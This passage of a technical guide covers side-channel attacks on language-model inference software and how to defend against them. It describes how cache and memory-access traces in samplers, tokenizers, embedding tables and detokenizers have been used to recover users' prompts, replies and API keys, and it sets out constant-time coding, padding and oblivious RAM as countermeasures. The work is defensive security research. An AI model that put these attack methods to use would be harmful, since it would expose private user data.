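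The third line subtracts z from every score, which sets the scores of removed tokens to minus infinity and leaves the others unchanged. The processor executes the same instructions for every token, so an observer who watches which instructions run cannot tell which tokens were removed.

The repaired loop took 1.15 times as long on average, which added about 0.1% to the running time of the sampling routine. Over a simulated text of 2,700 words, the repaired program was 0.3% faster, a difference the team attributes to fluctuations in the processor's load. GPT-2 usually removes far more tokens than it keeps, so the original loop already visited most of the vocabulary, which is probably why the repair slowed it so little. To check the repair, the researchers plotted the loop's running time against the nucleus size and found a weaker relationship than before. They did not report repeating the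 whole attack on the repaired code.

### What still depends on the input

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some processors leak which part of a cache line a program uses, and that some floating-point operations take longer for certain values. The lines of code they left unchanged depend more heavily on the input.

The sort is one possible source of the leak. Common sorting routines choose what to compare and move next based on the values they find, so their branches and memory accesses can depend on the model's scores and therefore on the text.

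The other is the order of the writes. The repaired loop visits every token, but from most to least probable, so the sequence of addresses it writes to is the model's ranking of the whole vocabulary. That ranking contains much more information than the size of the nucleus. GPT-2's scores fill about 200 kilobytes, or roughly 50 memory pages. Someone who saw the order in which the program touched those pages would learn approximately where in the vocabulary the most probable tokens were. If they could see which cache line each write touched, they could narrow the token at each rank down to about 16 candidates.

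An ordinary program on the same machine would have difficulty exploiting this. The scores are in the victim's private memory, so Flush+Reload cannot reach them, and the writes happen too quickly for Prime+Probe to separate easily. A developer who must defend against the host of a confidential virtual machine could find the lowest score in the nucleus, then compare every token with it in vocabulary order, using a fixed rule for ties. This makes the order of the writes independent of the text, but the sort needs a separate fix.

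### Samplers in 2026

Hugging Face's transformers library has since reorganised this code. *Fix top_k_top_p_filtering having unexpected behavior* shows that by 2022 the old function passed the work to a class named TopPLogitsWarper. A developer who audits an application should read that class in the installed version. The amount of work depends on the text if the class gives PyTorch a list of tokens to remove, but it can stay fixed if the class gives PyTorch a mask covering the whole vocabulary. PyTorch runs either form on the processor that holds the scores, which is normally the GPU if the model runs there. Copies of the old function need the same check, because developers have adapted thomwolf's version for years and were still discussing it in October 2025.

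On supported Nvidia GPUs, vLLM normally samples with the FlashInfer library, which avoids sorting by drawing candidates until one qualifies. All the draws happen inside a single GPU program, and the number of draws can depend on how the model has spread its probabilities.

When FlashInfer is unavailable, or when a request specifies its own random seed, vLLM usually falls back on the algorithm from *Qrita*. Park and colleagues designed it for speed, and it raised the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 1.4 times. The algorithm looks for the cut-off score that separates the nucleus from the rest. It tries three cut-offs per round and stops when it finds the right one, after at most 18 rounds. To save work, it first searches a small set of high-scoring tokens and searches the whole vocabulary only if that set is too small. Both the number of rounds and the amount of data it reads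 therefore depend on the text.

For small batches that use only top-p, vLLM has a separate version that launches the same number of rounds for every input. Its developers chose this design because the general version was slow on small batches. These GPU programs are written in Triton, which may be unavailable on a CPU. Without it, vLLM sorts the scores, applies a mask to the entire vocabulary and writes the results back in sorted order. This is close to the repair by Sun and colleagues. The amount of work is fixed, but the order of the writes still follows the model's ranking.

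The clearest successor to the 2019 loop is in llama.cpp's CPU sampling code, in *llama-sampler.cpp*. To find the nucleus, it adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable, and stops when the total reaches the limit. The loop runs once for each token it keeps, whereas Hugging Face's ran once for each token it removed, but both counts reveal the nucleus size. If there are more than 1,024 candidates and they are unsorted, llama.cpp first sorts only the top 256. If the nucleus extends past those, it sorts the full list, which takes much more work and should be easier to notice. Users can limit the leak by applying a top-k filter first. With k set to 40, the list arrives already sorted and the loop cannot run more than 40 times.

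In early 2026, llama.cpp's *sampling : add support for backend sampling* introduced an option to sample on the GPU. This version calculates a mask of ones and zeros for the whole vocabulary, takes the logarithm (0 for a one, minus infinity for a zero), and adds the result to the scores. The arithmetic closely resembles the 2020 repair, but the developers chose it for a different reason: GPU programs in llama.cpp must fix the size of every list in advance, and the size of the nucleus can't be known by then. The protection is easy to lose, because if the user's chain of filters includes one that the GPU version doesn't support, that filter and everything after it, possibly including top-p, run on the CPU.

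Moving the sampler to the GPU stops the attack as Sun and colleagues carried it out, because the loop they watched was in a CPU library. Modern models may also be harder to fingerprint. Park and colleagues report that a model's predictions are typically concentrated in fewer than 100 tokens. In the Silk Road experiment, the attacker's typical error was between 400 and 490 tokens per word. If every nucleus had fewer than 100 tokens, that error would mask the differences between two texts, however long they were.

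However, GPT-2's nuclei were largest at the start of short posts, and a newer model given equally little context may still produce some large ones. A host that could count the passes of llama.cpp's CPU loop exactly would also have almost no measurement error, so differences of a few tokens per word might be enough to identify a long reply.

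## Writing inference code whose behaviour does not depend on the input

The repaired sampling loop protects against an observer who can only count its passes, but not against one who can see each write. Before judging or repairing any other inference code, a developer has to decide what the observer can see and what they are allowed to learn.

### The requirement

Let T(x) be the observer's trace for an input x. Let P(x) be the public parameters, which are the facts about x that the designer accepts an observer may learn. The code meets the requirement if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

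if P(x) = P(x′), then T(x) = T(x′).

When a program uses random numbers and produces a different trace each time it runs, T(x) and T(x′) must have the same probability distribution. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no observer with realistic computing power can tell the two distributions apart. This slightly weaker condition lets a program shuffle its data with a cryptographic key. Random delays meet neither condition, because the average running time still depends on the input.

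Everything the program computes from the input is also secret, including token numbers, the values inside the layers, the scores and the chosen word. The code may branch on the model's weights if only the input is confidential.

Which parts of the code need protection depends on what the observer can see. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tokenizer that hides its table lookups from a host who sees every cache line. They left in one comparison that branches depending on the text, because their observer sees memory accesses but not branches, and they name the instruction that would remove the branch.

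Public parameters usually include the model's architecture and some measure of length. In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt's length as public and assume that the tokenizer runs on the user's own trusted device. Qu and colleagues hide the values of an input's features but not which features are non-zero. They also measured the overhead of hiding those positions, which was at most 0.07% of the running time. A designer should measure this overhead before declaring a fact public.

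An observer can learn a lot about a prompt from its length. Lee and colleagues measured this on 20,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. An observer who has the list needs log₂ 20,000 = 14.29 bits of information to identify the prompt a user sent. The length in bytes supplied 8.75 of those bits, which left the equivalent of about 46 equally likely candidates, or about two for prompts longer than 500 bytes. Real observers rarely have a list that contains the exact prompt, so these figures overstate the danger for most users. They apply more directly to a service whose users choose from standard forms or template questions.

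### What it costs to pad a length

Suppose a service accepts prompts of 1 to 4,096 tokens. If every length is equally likely, an observer who sees the exact length learns log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If the program pads each prompt to one of 16 sizes, the observer learns at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The overhead from padding depends on how the designer spaces the sizes.

| Padded sizes | Most an observer learns | Extra tokens if all lengths are equally common | A 20-token prompt becomes |
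|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 12 bits | none | 20 |
| 16 equal steps: 256, 512, … 4,096 | 4 bits | 6% | 256 |
| 16 sizes in a constant ratio: 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 22, … 2,435, 4,096 | 4 bits | 25% | 22 |
| One size: 4,096 | 0 bits | 100% | 4,096 |

Padding prompts to evenly spaced lengths adds relatively little computation for long documents but wastes a lot on short questions. If each padded length is instead about 1.68 times the previous one, no prompt grows by more than about 68%. The work in most layers is proportional to the number of tokens, so it grows by at most the same percentage. In attention, where the model compares tokens with each other, the work grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it can rise by a factor of up to 2.8.

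At four bits per prompt, a conversation of ten messages can reveal up to 40 bits, so a designer who expects long conversations may want fewer sizes.

Padding works only if the program computes the padded positions in full and then masks them out of the result. A routine that skips them reveals the original length. Any other count that depends on the length must be padded in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' test, the number of table lookups gave an observer who already knew the byte length another 3.94 bits of information. Rounding that number up to a multiple of 1,600 reduced this to 0.01 bits.

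### Rules for tensor code

Code meets the requirement against an observer who sees instructions, memory addresses and running time if no branch, loop bound, memory address, allocation size, output shape or variable-time instruction depends on a secret. The examples below use PyTorch notation.

**Branches.** Compute both results and select one with a mask.

```
# before
y = a if score > limit else b
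# after
y = torch.where(score > limit, a, b)
```

The program now pays for both `a` and `b`, which matters if either is expensive.

**Loop bounds.** Run the loop a fixed number of times and ignore the steps after the answer is ready.

```
# before
while error(x) > tol:
    x = step(x)
# after
for _ in range(MAX_STEPS):
    x = torch.where(error(x) > tol, step(x), x)
```

Every input now takes as long as the slowest one. The loop that generates a reply has the same problem, because its running time depends on the reply's length. A designer can either make that length public or keep generating up to the next padded size and discard the extra output.

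**Memory addresses.** Read every entry and keep the one the program needs.

```
# before
row = table[secret]
# after
hit = torch.arange(len(table)) == secret
row = torch.where(hit[:, None], table, 0).sum(dim=0)
```

Here `hit` is true in one position and false everywhere else. A library function that builds this vector may not be a safe substitute, because it may write a single 1 at the secret position.

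**Output shapes.** Keep the full array and blank out the unwanted entries.

```
# before
kept = x[x > limit]
# after
kept = torch.where(x > limit, x, 0)
```

The original line uses boolean indexing, which returns only the elements that pass the test. The length of the result reveals how many passed, and so does the running time of the code that later processes it.

**Allocation sizes.** Reserve memory for the public size, not the exact one.

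```
# before
buffer = torch.empty(n_tokens, width)
# after
buffer = torch.empty(padded_size, width)
```

**Variable-time instructions.** Replace operations whose duration depends on the numbers involved.

```
# before
group = secret // 64
# after
group = secret >> 6
```

Shifting a non-negative integer right by six bits gives the same result as dividing it by 64. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with faster arithmetic, but they sometimes use a division instruction whose running time depends on the input. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes exploitable flaws that arose this way in Kyber and HQC, two encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

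Sorting needs a different algorithm. An oblivious sort makes the same comparisons in the same order for every input. To sort four scores, it can compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Each time, it puts the smaller score in the earlier position:

```
a, b = torch.minimum(a, b), torch.maximum(a, b)
```

These five steps sort any four scores. Bitonic sort extends the idea to any number of scores that is a power of two. For a vocabulary padded to 131,072 tokens, it takes about 10 million comparisons, while an ordinary sort takes a little over 2 million. Many of bitonic sort's comparisons can run at the same time, so the difference in running time on a GPU may be smaller.

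This would fix the sort that the 2020 repair to the sampler left unchanged. Nucleus sampling can also avoid sorting by searching for the cut-off score, as the Qrita algorithm does. But the program would halve the search interval a fixed number of times and apply a mask to the whole vocabulary at each step, so that neither the amount of work nor the memory addresses it accesses depend on the text.

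### Reading a whole table to hide one lookup

The embedding table is the hardest part of a language model to protect with these rules, because the program uses each token's number as an address. Consider a table with 128,256 rows of 2,048 two-byte numbers. An ordinary lookup reads one row of 4,096 bytes. A full scan reads

128,256 × 2,048 × 2 = 525,336,576 bytes,

or about 525 MB. At 50 GB per second, this takes roughly 10 milliseconds.

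One pass can serve every token of a prompt. For each row, the program compares the row's number with all the tokens and copies the row to the position of each match, using masks so that it does the same work whether or not a token matches. The memory traffic stays at 525 MB, but the processor makes about 263 million selections per token, so for a long prompt the selections take longer than reading the rows. During the reply, the model generates tokens one at a time, so each new token needs its own pass. This adds about 2 seconds to a 200-token reply.

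Umar and colleagues measured several ways of protecting the lookup. They ran GPT-2 medium, whose table has 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers, on a CPU inside Intel SGX with a 256-token prompt.

| Method | Time to first token | Time per further token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Full scan, repeated for each token | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms |
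| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Computed embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

The scan added about 20 milliseconds to each further token. If the table held four-byte numbers, PyTorch's default, the scan read only about 10 GB per second. An estimate based on the memory's nominal speed may therefore be several times too optimistic. In the prompt, the scan added only 1.4 milliseconds per token, probably because threads working on different tokens reused rows already in the cache.

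An attacker can get around a defence that loads the table into the cache just before an ordinary lookup. This defence seems to need less computation, and it should make every read equally fast. Some cryptographic libraries used it, but Bruhns (2026), in *Security and Confidentiality on Shared Computational Resources*, defeated it with an unprivileged program that removed the data from the cache after the library had loaded it and before the library used it.

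### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which row a program reads without reading every row. The number of lookups is public, but an observer cannot tell apart the traces of any two sequences with the same number of lookups.

Lee and colleagues use a version called square-root ORAM. The program stores the N rows of the table, together with √N dummy rows, in a secret random order. It also keeps a short list, the stash, of rows it has read recently. For each lookup, it scans the whole stash. If the row is not in the stash, the program reads it from its secret position and adds it to the stash. Otherwise, it reads an unused dummy row. Either way, the observer sees a scan of the stash and one read from a position that the program has not used before.

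After √N lookups, the program reshuffles all the rows with an oblivious sort. A table of 10,000 rows would have 100 dummies and a stash of 100 rows, and the program would reshuffle 10,100 rows after every 100 lookups. These reshuffles cause long pauses. Lee and colleagues avoid most of these pauses by keeping several shuffled copies of the table, which is easy because a tokenizer's tables never change.

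Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM spread the reshuffling over all the lookups. They keep the rows in a binary tree and assign each row to a random leaf. The row may be anywhere on the path from the root to that leaf, or in the stash. A lookup reads the entire path, assigns the row to a new random leaf and writes rows back to the tree. Two lookups of the same row therefore read unrelated paths. For GPT-2's table, a path has about 17 levels with room for four rows at each, so a lookup reads about 68 rows instead of all 50,257.

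The list of leaf assignments is also a table with a secret index, so the program has to hide those lookups too, usually with another, smaller ORAM. It also has to scan the stash obliviously. Umar and colleagues gave Path ORAM a stash of 150 rows, which it scans repeatedly while writing a path back. These scans help explain why Path ORAM took longer than the full scan on the prompt. Circuit ORAM reads two extra paths per lookup but needs a stash of only 10 rows.

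The computed embedding uses no table. The program applies a set of hash functions to the token's number and feeds the results to a few dense layers, which produce the row of numbers directly. It performs the same operations for every token. However, a developer cannot add this method to a finished model without further training. Umar and colleagues had to train all of GPT-2 medium further, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.0 compared with 14.6 for the original design. Circuit ORAM leaves the model unchanged and takes 37% more time on the prompt but only 4% more for each further token, so it is the easier choice for an existing model.

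Lookups take much more of the time in recommendation models, which may have dozens of tables, some with ten million rows. Umar and colleagues scanned the small tables and computed the embeddings for the large ones. On two advertising datasets, their fastest protected models still took 7.5 and 8.8 times as long as the unprotected ones.

### Why the rest of the network is easier

Most of a network's work is dense matrix multiplication, which performs the same multiplications and additions at the same addresses whatever the numbers are. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of over 90% for this share in many image networks. It reports that branches in the rest of Torch, the framework it uses, occur mainly in three places: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in a small region; and the last step, which picks the category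 with the highest probability.

To infer what an image showed, Grover and colleagues recorded which way the ReLU branches went in the last layers and trained a simple classifier on the records. From the memory trace alone, it identified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and classified small colour photographs into ten categories with 71% accuracy. The networks, which had access to the images, reached 99% and 79%. The attack used complete memory traces, so an attacker with noisier traces would do worse.

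Every such branch either assigned a value to a variable or did nothing. Grover and colleagues could therefore write a tool that finds the branches and replaces them with conditional moves. A conditional move is a processor instruction that copies a value from one register to another if a condition holds. It takes the same place in the program either way and does not touch memory. In simplified form, the tool turns the first line below into the second:

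```
if x < 0: x = 0
x = cmov(x < 0, 0, x)
```

Ohrimenko and colleagues had used the same technique in 2016, when they rewrote five machine-learning algorithms by hand to hide their memory accesses inside SGX. Grover and colleagues report that the protection added about 0.3% to the running time of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The automatic tool covered 11 image networks, some with hundreds of layers, which took on average 17.18% longer to run than ordinary versions outside SGX. Nearly all of this overhead came from SGX, which had to swap pages in and out when a model needed more than about 90 MB. The conditional moves added about 1%.

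To check the result, the team logged every instruction and memory address for the images in their datasets and found no differences between inputs. They did not address running time. Image networks also have no embedding table, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of the cost for a complete language model. Umar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the parts of a language model other than the embedding table. Attention, normalisation and the dense layers follow a fixed path for a given shape, and an oblivious search for the highest-scoring word took less than 0.4% of the generation time.

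### Optimisations that bring the leak back

A developer can lose these advantages by adding an optimisation that skips different work for different inputs. For example, a program might use Boolean indexing to drop tokens that seem unimportant, early stopping to skip the remaining layers for easy inputs, or sparse kernels to skip zeros and inactive parts of a layer.

SLIDE, a system for running very wide layers on CPUs, uses hash tables to find the few neurons likely to respond to an input and computes only those. Qu and colleagues point out that the hash buckets it reads therefore depend on the input. They built an oblivious version for training, which still computes a small subset of neurons but hides which ones. Inside a confidential virtual machine, it ran 13 to 470 times faster than a version that used Path ORAM, and it cut one job from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. An algorithm designed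 for one task can thus be much faster than one that uses general-purpose ORAM. Their guarantee covers the algorithm, and they do not claim that it still holds after compilation.

Many large models now have mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few of several subnetworks, called experts. The number of tokens each expert receives depends on the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) applies such a model to DNA sequences. Using only the token counts per expert, a simple classifier picked the right source genome out of 16 in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% by guessing.

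The remedy was padding. Filling every expert's batch up to the size of the largest one in the layer cut the classifier's accuracy to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many slots for tokens, but the size of the largest batch still varied with the input. Padding that also removed this variation required 2.71 times as many slots. The lighter padding may be adequate for a single short sequence, but one classifier's failure is weaker evidence of security than a trace that is the same for every input, and without padding the leak grew with the length of the sequence. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) also lists padding to a constant amount of work as a possible defence for language models.

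### What the compiler changes

A program can follow every rule in its source code and break them after compilation. Cryptographers often replace a branch with arithmetic on bits:

```
mask = -bit                        # all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if bit is 0
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

The result is x if the secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, traced what LLVM, a widely used compiler system, does with such code. One optimisation pass recognises the arithmetic as a choice between two values and replaces it with a general "select" operation. A later stage translates the select into instructions for the target processor. It sometimes uses a conditional move, but on RISC-V and older 32-bit x86 processors it produced a branch. In one library on 64-bit x86 and ARM, the compiled code used a conditional instruction to choose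 between two addresses and then read from the chosen one, so the secret determined which address was read.

Schneider and colleagues tested 5,716 compiled versions of eight cryptographic libraries. The compiler had introduced at least one secret-dependent branch in 7.5% of them and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 6.4%. One affected library was HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. The problems were less common on the 64-bit x86 and ARM processors that most servers use. Turning off optimisation reduced them but did not eliminate them. The team did not test how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit, so the percentages do not measure how often keys are at risk.

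Compilers also make the opposite change. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) explains that a compiler may turn the same conditional expression into either a conditional move or a branch. A ReLU written with an `if` may therefore be safe in one build of a framework and leak in another. For this reason, *DALC-CT* (2026) recommends checking the compiled program instead of its source.

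Tensor code in ordinary PyTorch may get some accidental protection, because one compiled routine computes the mask and another applies it, so no compiler processes both steps together. A tool that merges several operations into one routine to save time removes this separation. Custom code for a table scan has no such protection. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) illustrates the danger with a masked table scan, where a compiler may insert a branch that runs only at the secret index.

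Trail of Bits, a security company, proposed a new LLVM function that selects one of two values and that later compiler stages must not turn into a branch. The change was not yet part of LLVM on 22 May 2026, when LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) recorded a failure in the function's test. Until such a function is available, developers can write the critical instructions themselves. Grover and colleagues inserted conditional moves in assembly language, and Umar and colleagues used vector instructions that copy or keep each value according to a mask. Both approaches tie the code to one type of processor.

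Thomas Pornin, a cryptographer, has argued that developers can no longer keep a program's behaviour independent of its input by hand, because compilers analyse programs more deeply with each version and defeat the tricks developers use to prevent unwanted changes. *FreeSBee* (2026) adopts this argument and moves the work into compilation. A large inference framework would be much harder to protect than a cryptographic routine, so a developer would probably start with the few functions that handle tokens, scores and table lookups.

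### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the server's code cannot branch on the input's value or use it as a memory address. The user also doesn't have to trust the processor's manufacturer, as they would with SGX or confidential virtual machines.

Encrypted computation on large models is still very slow and needs a lot of network traffic. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates 4,454.9 seconds of computation per example for an encrypted method on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 0.037 seconds without protection. The traffic per example rises from 8 MB to 1,920 MB. These figures are for training that a client and a server share, so they are only a rough guide to inference. But the slowdown is about 120,000-fold, so inference would probably still be very slow even if the estimate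 were far off. Lee and colleagues consider encrypted computation too slow for interactive use and regard protected hardware as the most practical option today.

Table lookups are also a problem in encrypted inference. The server cannot use an encrypted token number as an address, so it has to turn the number into an encrypted vector with a single 1 and multiply the whole table by it. In the system that Cheon (2026) examines, building these vectors took 99.6% of the inference time. A new method reduced that share to 66.3%. If the rest of the work took the same time as before, the whole computation became roughly 80 times faster.

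Encrypted computation therefore suits small models and jobs that can wait, such as a hospital's overnight analysis of records that it is not allowed to entrust to outside hardware. The designer still has to choose public parameters and pad. CipherGenome processes DNA sequences under homomorphic encryption, but the number of tokens sent to each expert still identified the genome.

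## Checking the lookups that turn text into tokens and back

A language model relies on three tables that the program reads at addresses calculated from confidential text:

```
number = vocabulary[piece]    # tokenizer
row    = embedding[number]    # model input
piece  = decode[number]       # detokenizer
```

An observer who knows the table's layout and learns which address the program read can work out the token. Encrypting the memory does not prevent this, because anyone can download a public model's vocabulary, and only the position the program reads depends on the user.

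The size of each entry determines how many tokens the observer must choose between. An embedding row of 2,048 two-byte numbers fills 64 cache lines, so one observed line usually identifies the token. An entry in llama.cpp's decode table takes 40 bytes, so each 64-byte line holds parts of two or three entries. If an observer can only tell apart the 64 sets of a processor's nearest cache, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens leaves about 2,000 candidates per set. These differences explain much of the variation in what researchers have recovered.

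### The tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from llama.cpp's tokenizer while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. They played the part of the host, tracing memory accesses to single cache lines. For "Hello World", the tokenizer searches two of the lists in its hash map:

| Piece of text | List | Entries read, in order |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 2,813 | "PAINT", "Hello" |
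| " World" | 3,642 | " Gener", "thereum", " World" |

The program accesses the same page after every lookup, so the host can tell where each lookup ends. The last entry before that point is normally the token. Sometimes two entries share a cache line, as "Hello" and "fection" do here. The host can still rule out "fection", because the hash function is public and puts "fection" in list 1,712, but "PAINT" in list 2,813. If the tokenizer reads only one entry, the host can't make this comparison, so it chooses the candidate with the lowest address, which is usually right.

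The tokenizer builds long tokens out of short ones, so it also looks up many fragments that do not end up as tokens. A trace therefore contains many pieces such as "lea" and "ase re". But llama.cpp finishes each line of the prompt by looking up its final tokens in order, so the whole line also appears as one readable stretch. Hornetz and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small commercial language model, to pick out these stretches.

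The host first has to find the entries in physical memory. Llama 3.2's 128,256 entries occupy 2,175 pages, and their positions within a page are always the same, so locating one token per page is enough. For each of these tokens, the host sends a prompt that repeats the token, a second that repeats it twice as often, and a third that repeats a different token. It looks for a page whose accesses double with the second prompt and disappear with the third. This took about 10 seconds per page, or six hours in total, but the layout doesn't change until the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues also describe a way to test 50 tokens at once, which would reduce the number of prompts from about 4,000 to 120.

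They then traced 500 one-sentence questions, each processed only once. They scored each recovered text P′ against the original P by

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

where d is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |P| is the length of P. The average was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, with 287 and 316 questions recovered exactly. In another test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles. The raw output contained the correct card number, expiry date and security code together in 79.2% of the Llama profiles and 93.6% of the Gemma profiles. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would barely notice.

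The virtual machine in these experiments had one virtual processor and handled one prompt at a time. A commercial server tokenizes prompts from many users at once, which could make their traces harder to separate. For the accuracy tests, the team also assumed that the host had already located the entries. Still, the attack needs neither the model's weights nor access to the GPU. In November 2025, the team notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI.

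Switching to another tokenizer library would not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues explain how the same kind of trace reveals text in Hugging Face's tokenizer, which uses *byte-pair encoding*. The tokenizer splits a word into characters, looks up each pair of neighbours in a table of permitted merges, joins the pair with the best rank, and repeats until no merge applies. For " BPE", it first looks up the space with "B", "B" with "P", and "P" with "E". If the next round includes a pair that starts with " B", the space and "B" must have merged. An observer can work out each merge in this way until only the final tokens remain.

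Two optimisations in the same library cause separate leaks, so a reviewer should look for them too. The library keeps a cache of recent merges, and whether a word is in it depends on earlier text. The `ignore_merges` option, which is on by default for Llama 3.1, skips merging if the vocabulary already contains the whole word. Lee and colleagues turned both off in their protected version and confirmed that turning off `ignore_merges` did not change the tokens.

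### The embedding table

Rajat, Wang and Annavaram warned in *LAORAM* (2021), a paper about training, that knowing which embedding rows a program reads is enough to compromise the input. Four years later, two teams used this information to recover text from language models running on an ordinary computer.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Flush+Reload in *I Know What You Said*. The attack needs shared memory, which programs for running local models usually provide because they map the model file directly into memory instead of copying it, so any other program that opens the file gets the same physical pages. The attacker can calculate each row's address from the public file format, then watch which rows the model reads.

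The model also looks up the tokens it generates, so this table leaks both the prompt and the reply. The reply is easier to recover because its tokens arrive in order and at regular intervals. A gap twice the usual length suggests a missed token, and an extra reading between two regular ones is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to correct these errors. The prompt's tokens arrive almost simultaneously and in scrambled order, so they used a second language model to put them in order, with the recovered reply as context. They trained both models on synthetic data, and the attacker never had to send the victim's model a prompt.

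Across five models running in llama.cpp, the average similarity was 94.8% for replies and 82.7% for prompts. Removing the model that corrected the replies lowered the similarity by only about 10 percentage points, so most of the text was already in the trace. In the four datasets where prompts averaged between 12 and 57 tokens, prompt similarity was between 66% and 91%. In the fifth, where prompts averaged about 180 to 209 tokens, it fell to between 32% and 34%, because the number of possible token orders grows so quickly with prompt length.

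Gao and colleagues also report that the recovered prompts scored an average of 98.0% for similarity in meaning to the originals. Much of this similarity may come from the reply, which often restates the question. In one of their tests, a model given only the recovered reply scored 91.5%, compared with 96.9% when it was also given the prompt's trace.

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, also used Flush+Reload on the embedding table, but watched only a few hundred of its rows. Their program checked the rows one after another in a loop. Watching more rows covered more of the vocabulary but lengthened the loop, so evidence could disappear from the cache before the program returned to a row. About 200 rows worked best, and the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in ordinary English in one pass.

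Random secrets were easier to recover than prose. The team tested an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, with 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. Such keys break into a fairly small set of tokens, so the attacker can watch a larger share of them. One pass recovered 80% to 90% of the key on average. If the attacker knew which three to six digits were missing, there would be between 4,096 and about 17 million possibilities left to try. Getting the whole key from the cache required seeing it repeatedly and watching different rows each time, which took 66 interactions when watching 50 rows and 9 when watching 400.

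The sources disagree about how often these attacks are possible on a computer with a GPU. Weiss and colleagues argue that the embedding table is on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there, which would put it out of the attacker's reach. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that their attack worked because of *unified memory*, an Nvidia feature that keeps CPU and GPU copies of data synchronised. But Gao and colleagues tested ten programs with default settings, and the attack worked on all ten when the model ran on the CPU and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's transformers library, which looked up the table's rows on the GPU.

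The test by Gao and colleagues is the best evidence on this point, although it used only 20 prompts and software from early 2025. It also suggests a simpler explanation for Adiletta and Sunar's result. They used llama.cpp, one of the nine programs in which the CPU does the lookup even when the GPU does most other work. A developer should check where the lookup runs, not just whether the model uses a GPU. In transformers, `model.get_input_embeddings().weight.device` gives the table's location.

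Noise from the processor is an unreliable defence. On a recent Intel chip, a feature that loads data in advance produced 5.6 million false readings per second in a standard version of the attack. Gao and colleagues avoided these by changing how their program stored its list of addresses.

### The detokenizer

Weiss and colleagues attacked the decode table, which every text-generating system needs in some form. Their method works with the default settings of common local programs, even if no model data is shared and the embedding lookup doesn't run on the CPU. It requires *simultaneous multithreading*, a processor feature, usually on by default, that lets one core run two programs at once. The attacker's program runs on the same core as the victim's and monitors the small cache they share.

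This cache has only 64 sets, so thousands of tokens leave similar traces. When Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a token from one trace, it was right less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text. The method relies on some words being much more likely than others in context. It would presumably do poorly on an API key, because context doesn't help predict the key's characters.

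The attacker must first learn which traces belong to which tokens by sending prompts to the same running program. Asking the model to repeat chosen words took 250 requests and about six minutes. An attacker who wanted to look like a normal user needed about 7,650 ordinary requests over three hours to do nearly as well.

A language model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. In a test of the Phi-3-mini model running in llama.cpp on a desktop computer, the team recorded traces of individual tokens and matched them to existing texts, and 61.55% of the reconstructed 32-token openings passed. The rate fell to 30.12% when they attacked OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, as it answered prompts with the same model. This live result is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve because it includes the irregular timing of a real program. In a separate controlled test on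 a newer Intel processor, the rate was 38.40%.

Even these rates may be too high, because the judge accepted some poor reconstructions. In one, from a passage about symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, such as fatigue and sleep problems, the symptoms were attributed to "Cyanobacteria and fungi". Other reconstructions were perfect, including one of a passage about exercise and depression. An attacker would often learn the general topic but could not be sure which details were right.

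The host of a confidential virtual machine would have a much clearer view. Hornetz and colleagues expect that, under ideal conditions, it could identify the exact entry in llama.cpp's decode table by observing which cache lines each read touches, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it would be unwise to treat the 30% figure as an upper limit for confidential computing.

### Making the lookups oblivious

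The most thorough fix is to hide which entry the program reads. For the tokenizer, Hornetz and colleagues replaced the ordinary hash map with an *oblivious map*, which makes the memory accesses of any two lookups indistinguishable. Each lookup took between 52 and 369 times as long, depending on how much space the map reserved for each token's text. Lookups still took only microseconds, which the team considers acceptable for short prompts.

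Reserving less space per token saves memory but excludes the longest tokens. Llama 3.2 has tokens of up to 128 bytes, and a limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 of them. These made up 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. When one occurs, the tokenizer has to split its text into shorter tokens, so the model receives a different input than it would from the unprotected version.

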